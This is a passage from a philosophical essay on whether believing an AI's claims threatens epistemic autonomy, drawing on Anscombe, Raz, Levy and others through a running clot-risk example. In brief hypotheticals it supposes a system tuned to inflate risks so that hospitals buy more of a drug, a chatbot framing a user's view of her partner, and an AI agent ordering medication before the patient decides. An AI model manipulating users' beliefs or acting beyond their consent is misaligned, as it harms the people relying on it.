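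*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* uses two students to show that it matters how a person defers. Evan reads an argument for vegetarianism, finds his classmates' objections just as convincing, and asks his professor what she thinks. Devan hasn't done the reading and goes along with the professor out of laziness. Both end up with the same belief on her word, but only Devan has shirked anything.

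The students' belief is a moral one, so the pessimists would object to Evan's deference too. Anscombe, in her essay *Authority in Morals*, doubted that morals are a special case. She answered the suggestion that bad moral teachers do unusual damage by saying that even people with a terrible upbringing know how to protest against injustice and lying. She answered the suggestion that morals are more necessary to life than other subjects by saying that children also need to learn about numbers and health. She granted that moral teachers make mistakes, but thought other teachers do too. She compared conscience with memory, which everyone has to rely on but only a fool treats as final. For example, someone who can't remember whether she attended a meeting in December does well to check the minutes.

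If Anscombe is right, people can reasonably take both facts and moral views from others, and there is no reason to draw Wolff's contrast. If Wolff is right, the doctor may believe the 20% figure, but only because it concerns a factual matter. "You ought to treat this patient" is also a claim, and a doctor who believes it because the system produced it has accepted her duty on trust, as she would an explorer's report, without obeying anyone. Wolff's contrast therefore separates facts from duties, and it rules out some beliefs along with obedience.

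Believing and obeying can also be hard to tell apart when an AI's output appears on a screen. Somebody had to choose the threshold for "high risk", even though the label looks like a statement of fact. A sensible threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to cause a bleed.

### Making an act right and making a claim true

Anscombe proposed a difference that holds for any subject matter. Someone with authority over people's actions can decide, within limits, what they are to do, and the decision makes it right for them to do it. Nobody has this power over belief, because "no decision can make something a true thing for you to think".

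McMyler illustrates the point in *Theoretical Anarchism* with the rule of the road. If a group puts one person in charge of choosing which side to drive on, neither side is correct until she chooses. Her announcement that everyone must drive on the right makes the right side correct, whereas a climate scientist's announcement that the planet is warming does not make it true.

McMyler accepts this difference but denies that it affects the paradox, because practical authorities do more than settle matters that could go either way. Two parties may disagree about whether one of them broke a contract and agree to abide by an arbitrator's decision. Whether he broke it is already a fact, which the arbitrator has to discover. Her ruling gives the losing party a binding reason to pay, but it doesn't make payment the correct outcome. She resembles the scientist in this respect, but she still has authority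 over what the parties do. They suspend their own judgement in favour of hers, as people do with the person who chose the side of the road, and this is what the anarchist objects to.

McMyler adds that a belief can be "right" either because it is true or because the person has good enough reason to hold it. A scientist can give her hearers good enough reason to believe a claim by stating it, though stating it doesn't make it true.

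The arbitrator example does not completely remove the difference between believing and obeying, because a mistaken ruling can still create an obligation. Suppose she wrongly orders a party who kept the contract to pay. He probably still owes the money, since he agreed to abide by her decision. A scientist's mistaken claim may mislead people, but nobody owes it to her to go on believing it.

Keren makes a similar point using what Raz calls the no-difference thesis. On this thesis, an authority should only direct people to do what they ought to do anyway, so its directives should make no difference to what they ought to do. Raz rejects the thesis because a law, such as the rule of the road, can create a duty that nobody had before. Keren thinks the thesis is nevertheless true of belief. If an authority has no good reasons for what she says, her saying it gives her hearers only a misleading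 reason to believe it. On his account, an epistemic authority passes on the support of her own reasons and can't create new support by speaking. A hearer is therefore justified in believing her only if the hearer is justified in thinking that she has good reasons.

Zagzebski answers that the thesis is false of belief as well. When an authority tells her something, she gains a new reason to believe it, not just another reason to believe what she already had reason to believe. She agrees with Keren that an epistemic authority needs its own reasons, while a practical authority can create reasons where there were none. But she takes the need for reasons to be a condition on exercising authority responsibly, which applies to the speaker, not the listener.

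Zagzebski and Keren seem to mean different things by a reason. What the doctor knows supports 5% before she looks at the screen and 20% afterwards. Zagzebski has this change in mind, and Keren grants it. But he argues that the shadow was on the scan all along, and that the system's figure is worth believing only if it is based on something like that shadow.

Keren's point shows a practical difference between an AI's directives and its claims. Suppose two drugs are equally good for a patient and the system picks one at random. Once the hospital adopts that choice as the ward's plan, the staff have a reason to use that drug. But if a chatbot picks a probability at random, a doctor who believes it has no good reason to, though she may have an excuse. She therefore needs some assurance about what the number is based on. A trial can provide this even if nobody knows how the system works, because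 estimates that keep matching new patients' outcomes almost certainly depend on something about those patients.

How much this difference helps depends on what autonomy is supposed to protect. Wolff describes the autonomous person as "not subject to the will of another", and Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". The person who decides which side of the road everyone drives on has a real choice, and everyone else has to follow it. A scientist who speaks honestly has no such choice about what to report, since the facts constrain her as much as they constrain her hearers. So believing an honest claim avoids one part of the paradox, because it doesn't involve submitting to anybody's will.

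But Wolff also wants each person to make up her own mind, and Anscombe's distinction doesn't help with that. The doctor has put aside her own estimate, whether the 20% came from a scan or from somebody's decision. And believing a report protects her from another person's will only if the report is honest. If a company tunes its system to report higher risks so that hospitals will buy more of a drug, a doctor who trusts those reports unknowingly serves the company's purposes.

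### Obeying an order one thinks mistaken

A soldier can think an order is a mistake and still respect her officer's authority by carrying it out. Anscombe pointed out that belief does not work this way. If the doctor thinks the system is wrong to put the chance of a clot at 20%, she has already rejected its authority on the question. Someone might conclude that the suspension of judgement involved in obedience has no counterpart in belief, so the paradox could not arise for belief.

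McMyler replies that this comparison is lopsided. Just as nobody can rationally believe that a claim is both true and false, nobody can rationally intend both to take a hill and not to take it. The soldier intends to take the hill, and when she says that the order is mistaken, she may mean only that taking the hill would not be the thing to do without the order.

A hearer can be in the same position. Suppose a friend tells you that something very improbable once happened to her. You object that such things almost never happen. She agrees, but says you will just have to believe her. You may reasonably believe her, while recognising that you would not have believed it without her word.

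McMyler uses Anscombe's distinction between two senses of "judging for oneself" to explain what these cases have in common. In the first sense, it just means judging, which everyone who holds a belief must do. In the second, it means judging on grounds one can see for oneself. The doctor who adopts 20% judges for herself only in the first sense, since the grounds she can see support 5%. Likewise, the soldier decides for herself to take the hill, but not on grounds she can see.

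According to the fifth step of the paradox, the doctor can accept a conflicting claim only by going against what *she judges* she has most reason to believe. The distinction exposes a weakness in this step, because "judges" has two senses. If it means reaching a judgment on any grounds, the step is false, because she now judges that 20% is the better estimate. If it means judging on grounds she can see, the step is true, but Anscombe thinks only a foolish person insists on always judging for herself in that sense. The argument about obedience has the same weakness, so the distinction supports McMyler's view that the paradox holds for both belief and obedience or for neither.

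But his account of the soldier seems to overlook that she may still think the order is mistaken after considering everything, including the fact that an experienced officer gave it. In the earlier example, a doctor who started with an estimate of 1% should still have withheld the drug after taking "start the drug" as evidence. If the hospital requires her to follow the directive, she will give the drug while believing, on all the evidence, that the patient would be better off without it. She cannot believe the system's claim in the same way, because if she considers it along with everything else and still thinks it is false, she does not believe it.

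This difference partly favours belief, because believing an AI never requires a person to go against her final view of the facts, whereas obeying can require her to go against her final view of what is best. But the soldier still has her opinion of the order, so she can protest, ask for a review, or tell an inquiry what she thought at the time. A doctor who has replaced her 5% estimate with the AI's 20% may remember that she once disagreed, but she no longer has a dissenting opinion to report.

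Anscombe noticed another way in which believing can be more passive than obeying. People can believe what they hear without reflection, but doing what one is told always takes some interpretation, so "however obedient one is, one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". A doctor who follows the instruction "start the drug" has to check that she has the right patient, choose the dose and decide whether the drug can wait until the nurse is free. She may only have to read "there is a 20% chance of a clot" to believe it.

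*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* builds on this remark to argue that obedience can't relieve anyone of responsibility. A person obeys intentionally, and she has to fit the instruction into her own aims. In the paper's example, Anwar's father tells him not to eat before sundown during Ramadan. Anwar goes hiking, forgets to pack food and can't get back until after dark. He does what his father said, but he isn't obeying, because the instruction has nothing to do with why he isn't eating. If he had fasted because his father told him to, the fast would have been his own act and he would have been responsible for it.

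Wolff could accept all of this, since he too thinks that people remain responsible for what they do under orders. He objects that they fail to *take* responsibility when they don't try to find out whether the orders are right. Anscombe's claim that nobody has a duty to reach every judgement unaided is a better answer to him, and it applies to both belief and obedience.

### Believing on command

Belief may not require reflection, but people can't believe something just because they are ordered to. The ward doctor can obey the hospital's instruction to write the system's figure of "20%" in the notes. If the hospital also tells her to believe the figure, she can't do so just by deciding to, even for a bonus. At most, she can do something that might convince her, such as reading the trial results. McMyler observes that a command to bring about a belief, whether by collecting evidence or by swallowing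 a pill, gives a reason for action. The command has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

According to *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, Anscombe held that fallible teachers have a right to pupils who are generally prepared to believe them, but no right to be believed on every occasion. She thought that moral education depends more on teachers' right to be obeyed, because children learn to act well by practice.

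Keren nevertheless thinks an epistemic authority can give people a duty to believe, and points out that we criticise laypeople who refuse to defer to scientists. Zagzebski prefers to speak of what a rational person "should" do, but doesn't regard this as a serious disagreement. Neither "duty" nor "should" implies that people choose their beliefs. Someone who sees flames coming through a neighbour's roof ought to believe the house is on fire, though she doesn't decide to believe it.

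The paradox for belief arises if the system's claim replaces the doctor's own judgement, which could happen without any decision on her part. Losing her judgement involuntarily would hardly be better for her autonomy than giving it up on purpose. She also has a good deal of indirect control over what she believes, since she decides whether to open the system and whether to examine the patient first.

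People who use an AI's claims do not always believe them. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguish belief from *acceptance*, a chosen policy of treating a claim as true. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do or think. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the defence without believing it. Bratman emphasises that what people accept can vary with the context, while what they believe at a given time does not. Someone planning building work may assume that the cost will be at the top of the builder's range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster, but she would not assume this if someone offered her a bet on the final cost.

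In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) uses this distinction against Raz, who holds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis supports something weaker. If people would do better by following an authority, they have reason to believe only that they are justified in acting *as if* it were legitimate. In her main example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member might comply because the club runs better when people follow the board's rules, without ever forming a view about whether the board has any right to make those rules.

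The doctor can treat the system's claims in the same way. She might use 20% as her working figure when she decides about the drug, while suspecting that the true chance is nearer 5%. She is then more like the soldier than like a believer, because acceptance is something she does, it can exist alongside disbelief, and the hospital can order it.

Acceptance therefore falls under the original paradox about action. The doctor is obeying the hospital if she uses the 20% because it tells her to, but if she adopts the policy because she has read the trial results, she has made up her own mind, like Wolff's passenger who decides to go along with the captain. Wolff might still object that she doesn't consider each patient afresh.

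AI users probably practise both belief and acceptance. A programmer who tests a model's code before keeping it has only accepted it for the moment. If someone asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed, repeats the date to a friend a month later and is surprised to learn it was wrong, they had come to believe it. A driver who follows a navigation device through a strange town is harder to classify, since she may have no opinion about whether the route is the fastest. Her driving doesn't show whether she believes it is, just as a doctor who believes the 20% and a doctor who merely accepts it may give the same drug. A better test is whether a person relies on the claim for other purposes or would vouch for it to somebody else.

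Acceptance lets a careful user act on an AI's claim while keeping her own opinion, but it may be hard to sustain. If the doctor copies the system's figure into the notes on Monday, she may forget by Thursday that she doubted it, and a colleague who reads the notes will have no way of knowing. Acceptance also provides only a working assumption, which is of little use to someone who wants to know the truth, such as a patient who asks what is wrong with him.

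### Questions to settle for oneself

Raz's independence condition excludes authority from matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Placani illustrates this with the same yacht club. A member who has no interest in water toys loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board. But if deciding for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that point, however good its rules were. Marriage is a clearer case, because most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matching service would choose better.

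Neither of Zagzebski's two theses about authority over belief includes a condition like this. They would need one only if, for some questions of fact, it were better to reach one's own answer than the correct one. Whether a patient has a clot is clearly not such a question, since the patient would object if his doctor preferred her own estimate to an accurate one.

Puzzles aren't a real exception. Someone working on a chess problem doesn't want a computer to give her the solution because she wants to find the right answer by her own efforts. She doesn't prefer her own wrong answer to the right one, and if the computer shows that her solution fails, she will give it up.

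A judge may forbid jurors to ask a chatbot whether the defendant committed the crime, probably even if the chatbot were very accurate. However, the law reserves the verdict for the jurors, and a verdict is closer to acceptance than to belief. A juror who has accidentally seen evidence the court excluded may be convinced that the defendant is guilty and still have to vote to acquit.

Some questions about a person's future are hers to settle. Suppose an AI system reads a woman's messages and predicts that she will leave her job within a year. Suppose also that such predictions are right nine times out of ten. If she is still deciding, she can't treat the prediction as the answer, because her decision will make it true or false. This is an exception to Anscombe's rule that no decision can make a claim true. The prediction is about a fact, but her question is what to do, so the independence condition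 applies to her question as usual.

For other facts, independence seems to protect a person's choice about whether to find out. Someone whose mother had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, may reasonably decline the test that would show whether she will develop it too, and that choice is hers. If she takes the test, though, she has no similar right to decide the result. If a hospital's AI system told her the result without asking whether she wanted to know, it would take an important choice away from her, even if the result was true.

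Authority over belief covers more questions than authority over action does. People should make some decisions themselves, however wise their adviser is, but there seem to be few plain facts on which they should refuse to believe a source that really does know better. A reliable enough AI could therefore have epistemic authority for someone on almost any factual question. Placani worries that people may be unable to compare the value of deciding correctly with the value of deciding for themselves. That worry has little force for belief, because a person rarely has any reason to prefer a less accurate belief merely because it is her own.

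This is also why people usually lose less by deferring about facts than by deferring about what to do. The doctor wanted her own estimate only as a way of getting the right one. If she loses anything by taking an accurate figure from the system, it is because she didn't work it out herself.

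## What thinking for oneself adds to having true beliefs

The ward doctor who takes an accurate figure from the clot system gets the true belief she wanted. Many philosophers still think something is missing if she gets most of her beliefs this way. They disagree about what is missing, partly because they use "epistemic autonomy" for several ideals with quite different requirements.

### Self-reliance

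The oldest of these ideals is that people should find things out for themselves. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that having other people's opinions floating in our brains makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when the opinions happen to be true. He thought we could no more know with other people's understanding than see with their eyes. By that standard, the doctor who believes the 20% figure has at best a true opinion, not knowledge.

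Readers often find the same ideal in Immanuel Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), which urges people to have the courage to use their own understanding. One of Kant's examples of immaturity is a person who lets a doctor decide his diet for him. But Kant blames people for their immaturity only when they lack resolve and courage rather than understanding. He is probably criticizing someone who could think about his diet but finds it easier to pay somebody else, and may not be criticizing a patient who asks because he knows nothing about nutrition.

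In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes an ideal knower who takes nobody's word for anything. A being with much greater powers than ours might manage this and be better off, since other people's lies and mistakes could not mislead her. A human who tried it would know almost no history or science, and would not know her own date of birth. Fricker concludes that people with limited time and abilities should accept another person's word when they have good reason to think that person is sincere and better placed to know, and that refusing would often be irrational.

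### Governing whom to trust

Fricker's conclusion suggests a different ideal, in which a person governs her beliefs by choosing carefully whom to believe. Zagzebski's argument from self-government supports much the same ideal. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, collects several definitions of this kind, including Nathan King's, which requires people to rely on others "neither too much nor too little".

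On Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's more demanding account, an autonomous person makes an outside source of guidance her own by understanding it well enough to improvise with it. Levy objects that almost nobody understands more than a few subjects this well, and that anyone who does no longer needs outside guidance on those subjects. Roberts and Wood also offer a weaker condition, that she understand why the source deserves its authority. A doctor who has read a good trial of the clot system meets only the weaker condition.

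Even so, she did not run the trial herself. She trusts it because of the journal that published it and the reputation of the hospital that ran it, and she learned from other people that these are good signs. Levy thinks laypeople learn from others nearly all the clues they use to recognise experts. If he is right, a person can't decide on her own whom to trust before she begins to depend on others.

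### Levy's alternative

Levy would drop the ideal of intellectual autonomy. He imagines a planet like ours, except that its philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", or refusing to listen to others. When challenged, they explain that a virtuous person shouts down only the right people on the right occasions, and otherwise listens respectfully. They would agree with us about when to listen, but Levy thinks the name would still do harm by making people too ready to silence each other. He considers "intellectual autonomy" almost as bad a name for a virtue that mostly consists in thinking with others or deferring to them. The name seems to support people on social media who tell everyone to "do your own research". This harm is more an impression than a finding, since Levy admits that he knows of no systematic research on how the public responds to such calls.

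Levy borrows the term "intellectual interdependence" from the philosopher Heather Battaly for the disposition to think with other people and to consult them. Battaly thinks people need both this virtue and the virtue of thinking for themselves. One of her examples is a woman who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Battaly says the woman thinks for herself too much but doesn't defer too little, since nobody is yet reliable enough on this question to be worth deferring to. Levy replies that she does defer too little, because she could find out that the question is still open only by listening to experts in astronomy, evolution and other fields.

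Levy's interdependent thinker is not servile, because she considers whether a speaker is competent, whether other experts agree and whether the claim is plausible, and she contributes what she knows herself. The need to contribute makes Levy's ideal harder to meet with an AI than it might appear. If the doctor disputes the 20% with a radiologist, the radiologist may change his mind, and his next patient may benefit. Disputing it with the clot system changes nothing unless somebody records her objection and passes it on. A chatbot may revise its answer for her, but this usually doesn't help the next user. Someone who consults a chatbot all day can therefore draw a great deal from shared knowledge while adding very little to it.

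Levy's proposal covers only how people depend on each other for beliefs. It doesn't address autonomy in ethics and politics, so Wolff could accept all of it and still object to taking orders.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, keep the word "autonomy" but treat it as a matter of degree. They reject epistemic egoism, roughly the view that one's own faculties deserve a trust that other people's do not. On their account, autonomy typically involves working things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive abilities, and believing conscientiously. A person can have more or less of each. In their example, Agnes has very little autonomy when she uses the writing assistant Grammarly at age nine, but a lot when she uses it as a professional editor, because she can then judge its suggestions.

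This seems the most useful way to describe the doctor. She has worked out little about this patient's risk, but she trusts the system conscientiously and with good reason. With this account we can also identify a danger that we might miss with an all-or-nothing ideal. Bracker and van Woudenberg use the term "autonomy self-deception" for cases where people keep believing in their own competence while becoming dependent on a tool. An editor who accepts every suggestion for five years may still think she is the one judging. But treating autonomy as a matter of degree does not settle how much accuracy it would be worth giving up to work more things out oneself.

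### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

One answer is that people want more from thinking than accuracy. A pupil can learn from a calculator that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, which is 100². She may know this as securely as any mathematician, but she does not yet know why the total is a perfect square.

To see why, she can lay out dots. She starts with one dot, adds three around it to make a 2 × 2 square, then adds five to make a 3 × 3 square. Each odd number is the number of dots needed to enlarge one square to the next, because *k*² − (*k* − 1)² = 2*k* − 1. Once she sees this, she can try the same with cubes. The differences *k*³ − (*k* − 1)³ are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, so adding them up in order always gives a cube. For example, 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64. Understanding, in this sense, means grasping how facts depend on each other well enough to say what would follow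 if something were different. It led her to a new result that she would not have found from the calculator's total.

Levy reports that Zagzebski and Pritchard think testimony can't convey understanding, and that Kenneth Boyd disagrees. The pupil's case suggests a compromise, in which a person or an AI can tell her about the borders but she has to see for herself how they fit together. If she takes the answer and skips the explanation, she won't gain that understanding, whoever gave her the answer.

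An extreme case of this arose in mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes it as the most classical and compelling of the problems for which the institute offered prizes in 2000. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

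The next day the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

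So a person who knows no number theory can now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. She depends on other people and their programs, much as Levy describes. She has good reason to, because several independent checkers would all have to make the same mistake for the result to be wrong. The checks cover only the theorem. Alpöge's announcement also gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and readers had only his word for that. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

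Understanding has come much more slowly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026).

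The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize for now. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) explains that, under the prize rules, mathematicians must also understand a proof and broadly accept it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that nothing counts as a proof unless it gives people insight. That seems to conflate two things mathematicians want, knowing that a result is true and understanding why. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who needs one can now rely on it. But a mathematician has to understand the proof to tell whether the same ideas would solve a neighbouring problem.

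Understanding might also protect a belief against bad objections. Levy discusses Jonathan Matheson's argument that people who have thought a question through can better handle apparent counterevidence than people who took the answer on trust. Levy doubts that this holds for novices. He imagines two people who believe that humans are warming the climate, one from her own reading and the other on an expert's word. Both then hear that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do. The amateur researcher may never have come across this point, while the other person can dismiss it, confident that climate scientists have considered it.

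Levy seems right about the amateur. But someone who understands the subject does better than either of them, because she can explain that nature also absorbs about as much carbon dioxide as it emits, so the smaller amount humans add builds up year after year. The shrug also works only where the experts have considered the point. The ward doctor can't assume that the system's figure accounts for a long flight nobody entered in the patient's record. If she understands how sitting still for hours encourages clots, she will see that the flight matters and that the figure may be too low.

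Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, fears that people will stop seeking this kind of understanding because reliable answers remove much of the incentive. Hila also argues that language models only pass on information whose basis people have already established. The Riemann proof is a counterexample, and it makes Hila's fear more serious, since people can now rely on a result whose basis nobody has grasped. Mathematicians have so far responded by trying to grasp it, but a tenant who has the right answer about her deposit has much less reason to learn housing law.

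### How repeated deference might weaken a thinker

Taking one answer from a machine does a person little harm. Doing so every day for years might do more, but the evidence for this is uneven.

The doctor may lose a skill by not using it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) cites research on the "Google effect", in which people avoid remembering things they expect to be able to look up later. Psychologists have measured this effect for memory, but the doctor's judgement about clots may decay faster or slower than her memory for facts.

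The effect of losing it is easy to calculate, though. In the earlier example where a false belief was five times as bad as a true one was good, the doctor scored 48 by believing only the answers she and the system agreed on, and 40 by believing everything it said. If lack of practice lowers her accuracy from 70% to 60%, the system will be right in 86% of their disagreements. She then does best by always believing it, and scores 40. She is still right more often than not on her own, but her opinion no longer helps her decide when to doubt the system.

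When a doctor defers to the system, other people lose something too. Suppose eleven doctors are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than the system, which is right 90% of the time. If all eleven repeat the system's answer, they will also be right 90% of the time, and they will never disagree, so no one can use their disagreements to decide which patients to check again. Deferring raises each doctor's own accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the group loses its best way to catch the system's mistakes.

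This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. Levy cites experiments in which groups that deliberated did better than individuals, and in which some obstinacy helped, but these measured only people deliberating with each other. Levy thinks that outside the laboratory dissent helps only when institutions such as peer review give it a useful form. A hospital could do something similar by having radiologists read one scan in ten before they see the system's answer, which would also keep them in practice.

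A belief that someone takes from an AI can also affect what else she believes. Guingrich and her colleagues call the process "belief offloading" and give three conditions for it: the person adopts a belief at least partly because of the system's output, she reasons or acts on it, and she keeps relying on it in other situations. In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to her partner about his behaviour. The chatbot helps, but also suggests that he has been inconsiderate. She starts an argument because of this, comes to believe that he doesn't respect her, and begins to interpret other things he does in the same way.

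They contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the system do research but decides for herself what to believe. They also point out that one offloaded belief can produce many others. If someone accepts a chatbot's view of which newspapers are reliable, she may believe hundreds of stories without asking the chatbot about any of them.

The paper is conceptual and measures none of this. Its conditions also fit much ordinary testimony. The same three things could have happened if a friend had called the partner inconsiderate. Guingrich and her colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached on their own, but friends and teachers do that too. Scale may be a better reason to treat AI separately. Millions of people use the same few models, so one model's slant can start the same chain of beliefs in many of them at once, whereas friends have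 different slants.

Chains like these make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the system wrongly rules out a clot, and the doctor infers that the patient's heart is causing his breathlessness. The next day she may learn that he does have a clot but still believe his heart is the cause, because she has forgotten that she inferred this from the absence of a clot.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that there are other ways AI can make it harder for people to revise their beliefs. He adapts the example of Claire, who grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that science does not support this. Propagandists may use AI to target her with racist material. Her social media feed may show her only people who agree with her. AI may also make statistics so easy to find that she sees a correlation between skin colour and success and takes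 it to support her old belief, although the correlation does not show what causes success. Coeckelbergh accepts that Claire is still free to change her mind, and compares her to a shopper in a supermarket whose layout steers people towards certain products without forbidding others.

These arguments rest on an example and don't show how often such things happen. The first two are also more about who controls Claire's feed than about deference. If she asked a good chatbot, it could explain why the correlation proves so little, and she might change her mind sooner than she would have among her neighbours.

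Talking a question through with an AI carries a subtler risk. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, accepts that such conversations can help people consider more reasons and reflect on their aims. But a user may too quickly accept the AI's wording as what she had been trying to say. She would then feel that she had worked the matter out herself, when the AI had supplied the words and the distinctions. This too is an argument rather than an empirical finding, though many people will recognise the experience from letting someone else finish their sentence.

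### Effort for other questions

Deferring also frees time for other thinking. A doctor who saves ten minutes on each of twelve patients by deferring about the scans frees two hours of her shift. If she spends them talking to the patients, she may hear about the long flight that nobody recorded. Deferring could then make her a better thinker overall.

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, has suggested a similar shift in his field. He thinks mathematicians should give less credit for finding a proof first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. If AI finds more of the proofs, people will have more time to understand them.

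This is a good reply as long as the time goes to other questions, but the hospital may give the doctor more patients instead. She also has to decide which skills she can do without, and she may not know until the system fails. But the argument for self-reliance has the reverse problem, because checking a reliable figure takes time she could spend on something nobody has worked out yet.

### What developers ask of their models

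In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that asks Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy and rational agency". Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

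The constitution accepts that people properly trust doctors, encyclopedias and experts whose claims they can't check, provided that the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. This is close to the ideal of governing whom to trust. Anthropic also considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills should get a different kind of help.

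The constitution tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and revises it regularly. The first draft, from May 2024, told the assistant to inform people without trying to influence them. For example, it should give the facts to a user who thinks the earth is flat, but acknowledge that he can believe what he wants. The 2025 versions put more weight on objectivity and honesty. They forbid the assistant to steer users to serve its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. They also ask it to push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision.

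These documents set out what the companies want, and a model may not behave accordingly. But both treat beliefs differently from decisions, much as Raz's independence condition would suggest. A patient who wants to refuse the blood thinner should hear about the risks and then be free to refuse it. But if he would merely prefer his risk of a clot to be 5%, that gives him no claim to be told that it is 5%.

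## How an AI's claim can settle what you do

Treating beliefs differently from decisions makes sense only if a person who accepts an AI's facts still has a decision to make. Usually she does, but some facts leave her very little to decide, and some claims already include a judgment about what she should do.

### From a probability to an act

Suppose the clot system gives Tom and Nora the same 20% risk of a clot, and the ward doctor asks each of them whether they want the blood thinner. Each patient goes through several steps before taking the pill. They start with an estimate of how likely a clot is. They also have aims, such as staying alive and avoiding a serious bleed, and some sense of how much each aim matters to them. From the estimate and the aims, they judge which option is best. They then have to form the intention to act on that judgement, which people sometimes fail to do even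 when they have no doubt about it.

A short calculation shows how the estimate and the aims combine. Let *B* be the drug's benefit to a patient with a clot, and let *C* be its harm to a patient without one. If the chance of a clot is *p*, the expected gain from treatment is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. It is positive when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), called the treatment threshold. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule of this kind in 1975.

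Tom, a carpenter who lives alone, worries about bleeding with nobody there to help. For him *B* is 3 and *C* is 1, so his threshold is 25% and he declines the drug. Nora saw her father die of a clot. For her *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, so her threshold is 10% and she accepts. They believe the same figure but choose differently, and neither has made a mistake.

The directive "Start the drug" would have treated Tom and Nora alike. At 20%, the drug is worth taking only for someone whose *B* is more than four times their *C*. Showing the directive to everyone at 20% therefore assumes that they all meet this condition, and Tom and Nora differ on that point.

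We can estimate the effect of that assumption. Suppose there are 100 patients at 20%, half like Tom and half like Nora. Treatment has an expected gain of 1 for each patient like Nora and an expected loss of 0.2 for each patient like Tom. If everyone follows the directive, the total is 50 − 10 = 40. If everyone hears the probability and chooses correctly by their own aims, it is 50. But people sometimes misjudge what suits them, and if more than one in six patients in each group chooses wrongly, the total falls below 40 and the directive does better. So Raz's normal justification thesis could favour the directive, even though the directive ignores what patients want, unless choosing for themselves matters more here than choosing well.

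A factual claim leaves people a real choice only when their aims would lead them to act differently. Tom and Nora would choose differently about the drug if the chance of a clot were between 10% and 25%. At 5% they would both decline it, and at 60% they would both take it. Hearing "there's a fire in the corridor" settles what nearly everyone in the building will do, but it does so because they want to stay alive. A firefighter who hears the same words walks towards the fire to put it out.

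An AI can contribute at any of these steps. The clot system supplies the estimate. A chatbot might help Tom work out his aims by asking how he would feel about a month of bruises and a small risk of a bleed in the brain, but he might also adopt whatever weights it suggests. The chatbot could then do the arithmetic and tell him that, on the weights he gave, he would do better without the drug. Tom defers very little if he accepts that result, because he can see each number and change it.

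The last step is the easiest to overlook. A consent form with "treat" already ticked influences Tom's intention without changing his estimate or his aims. An AI agent with access to the pharmacy's ordering system could even order the drug before he had formed any intention.

### Claims about what a person ought to do

Suppose the screen instead shows Nora the sentence "all things considered, you ought to take the drug". By its form this is a claim, but it covers the estimate, the aims and the judgement all at once, and this makes possible what we can call the collapse argument:

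1. Nora believes that she ought, all things considered, to take the drug, because the system's output says so.
2. Rationality requires anyone who believes that she ought, all things considered, to do something to intend to do it.
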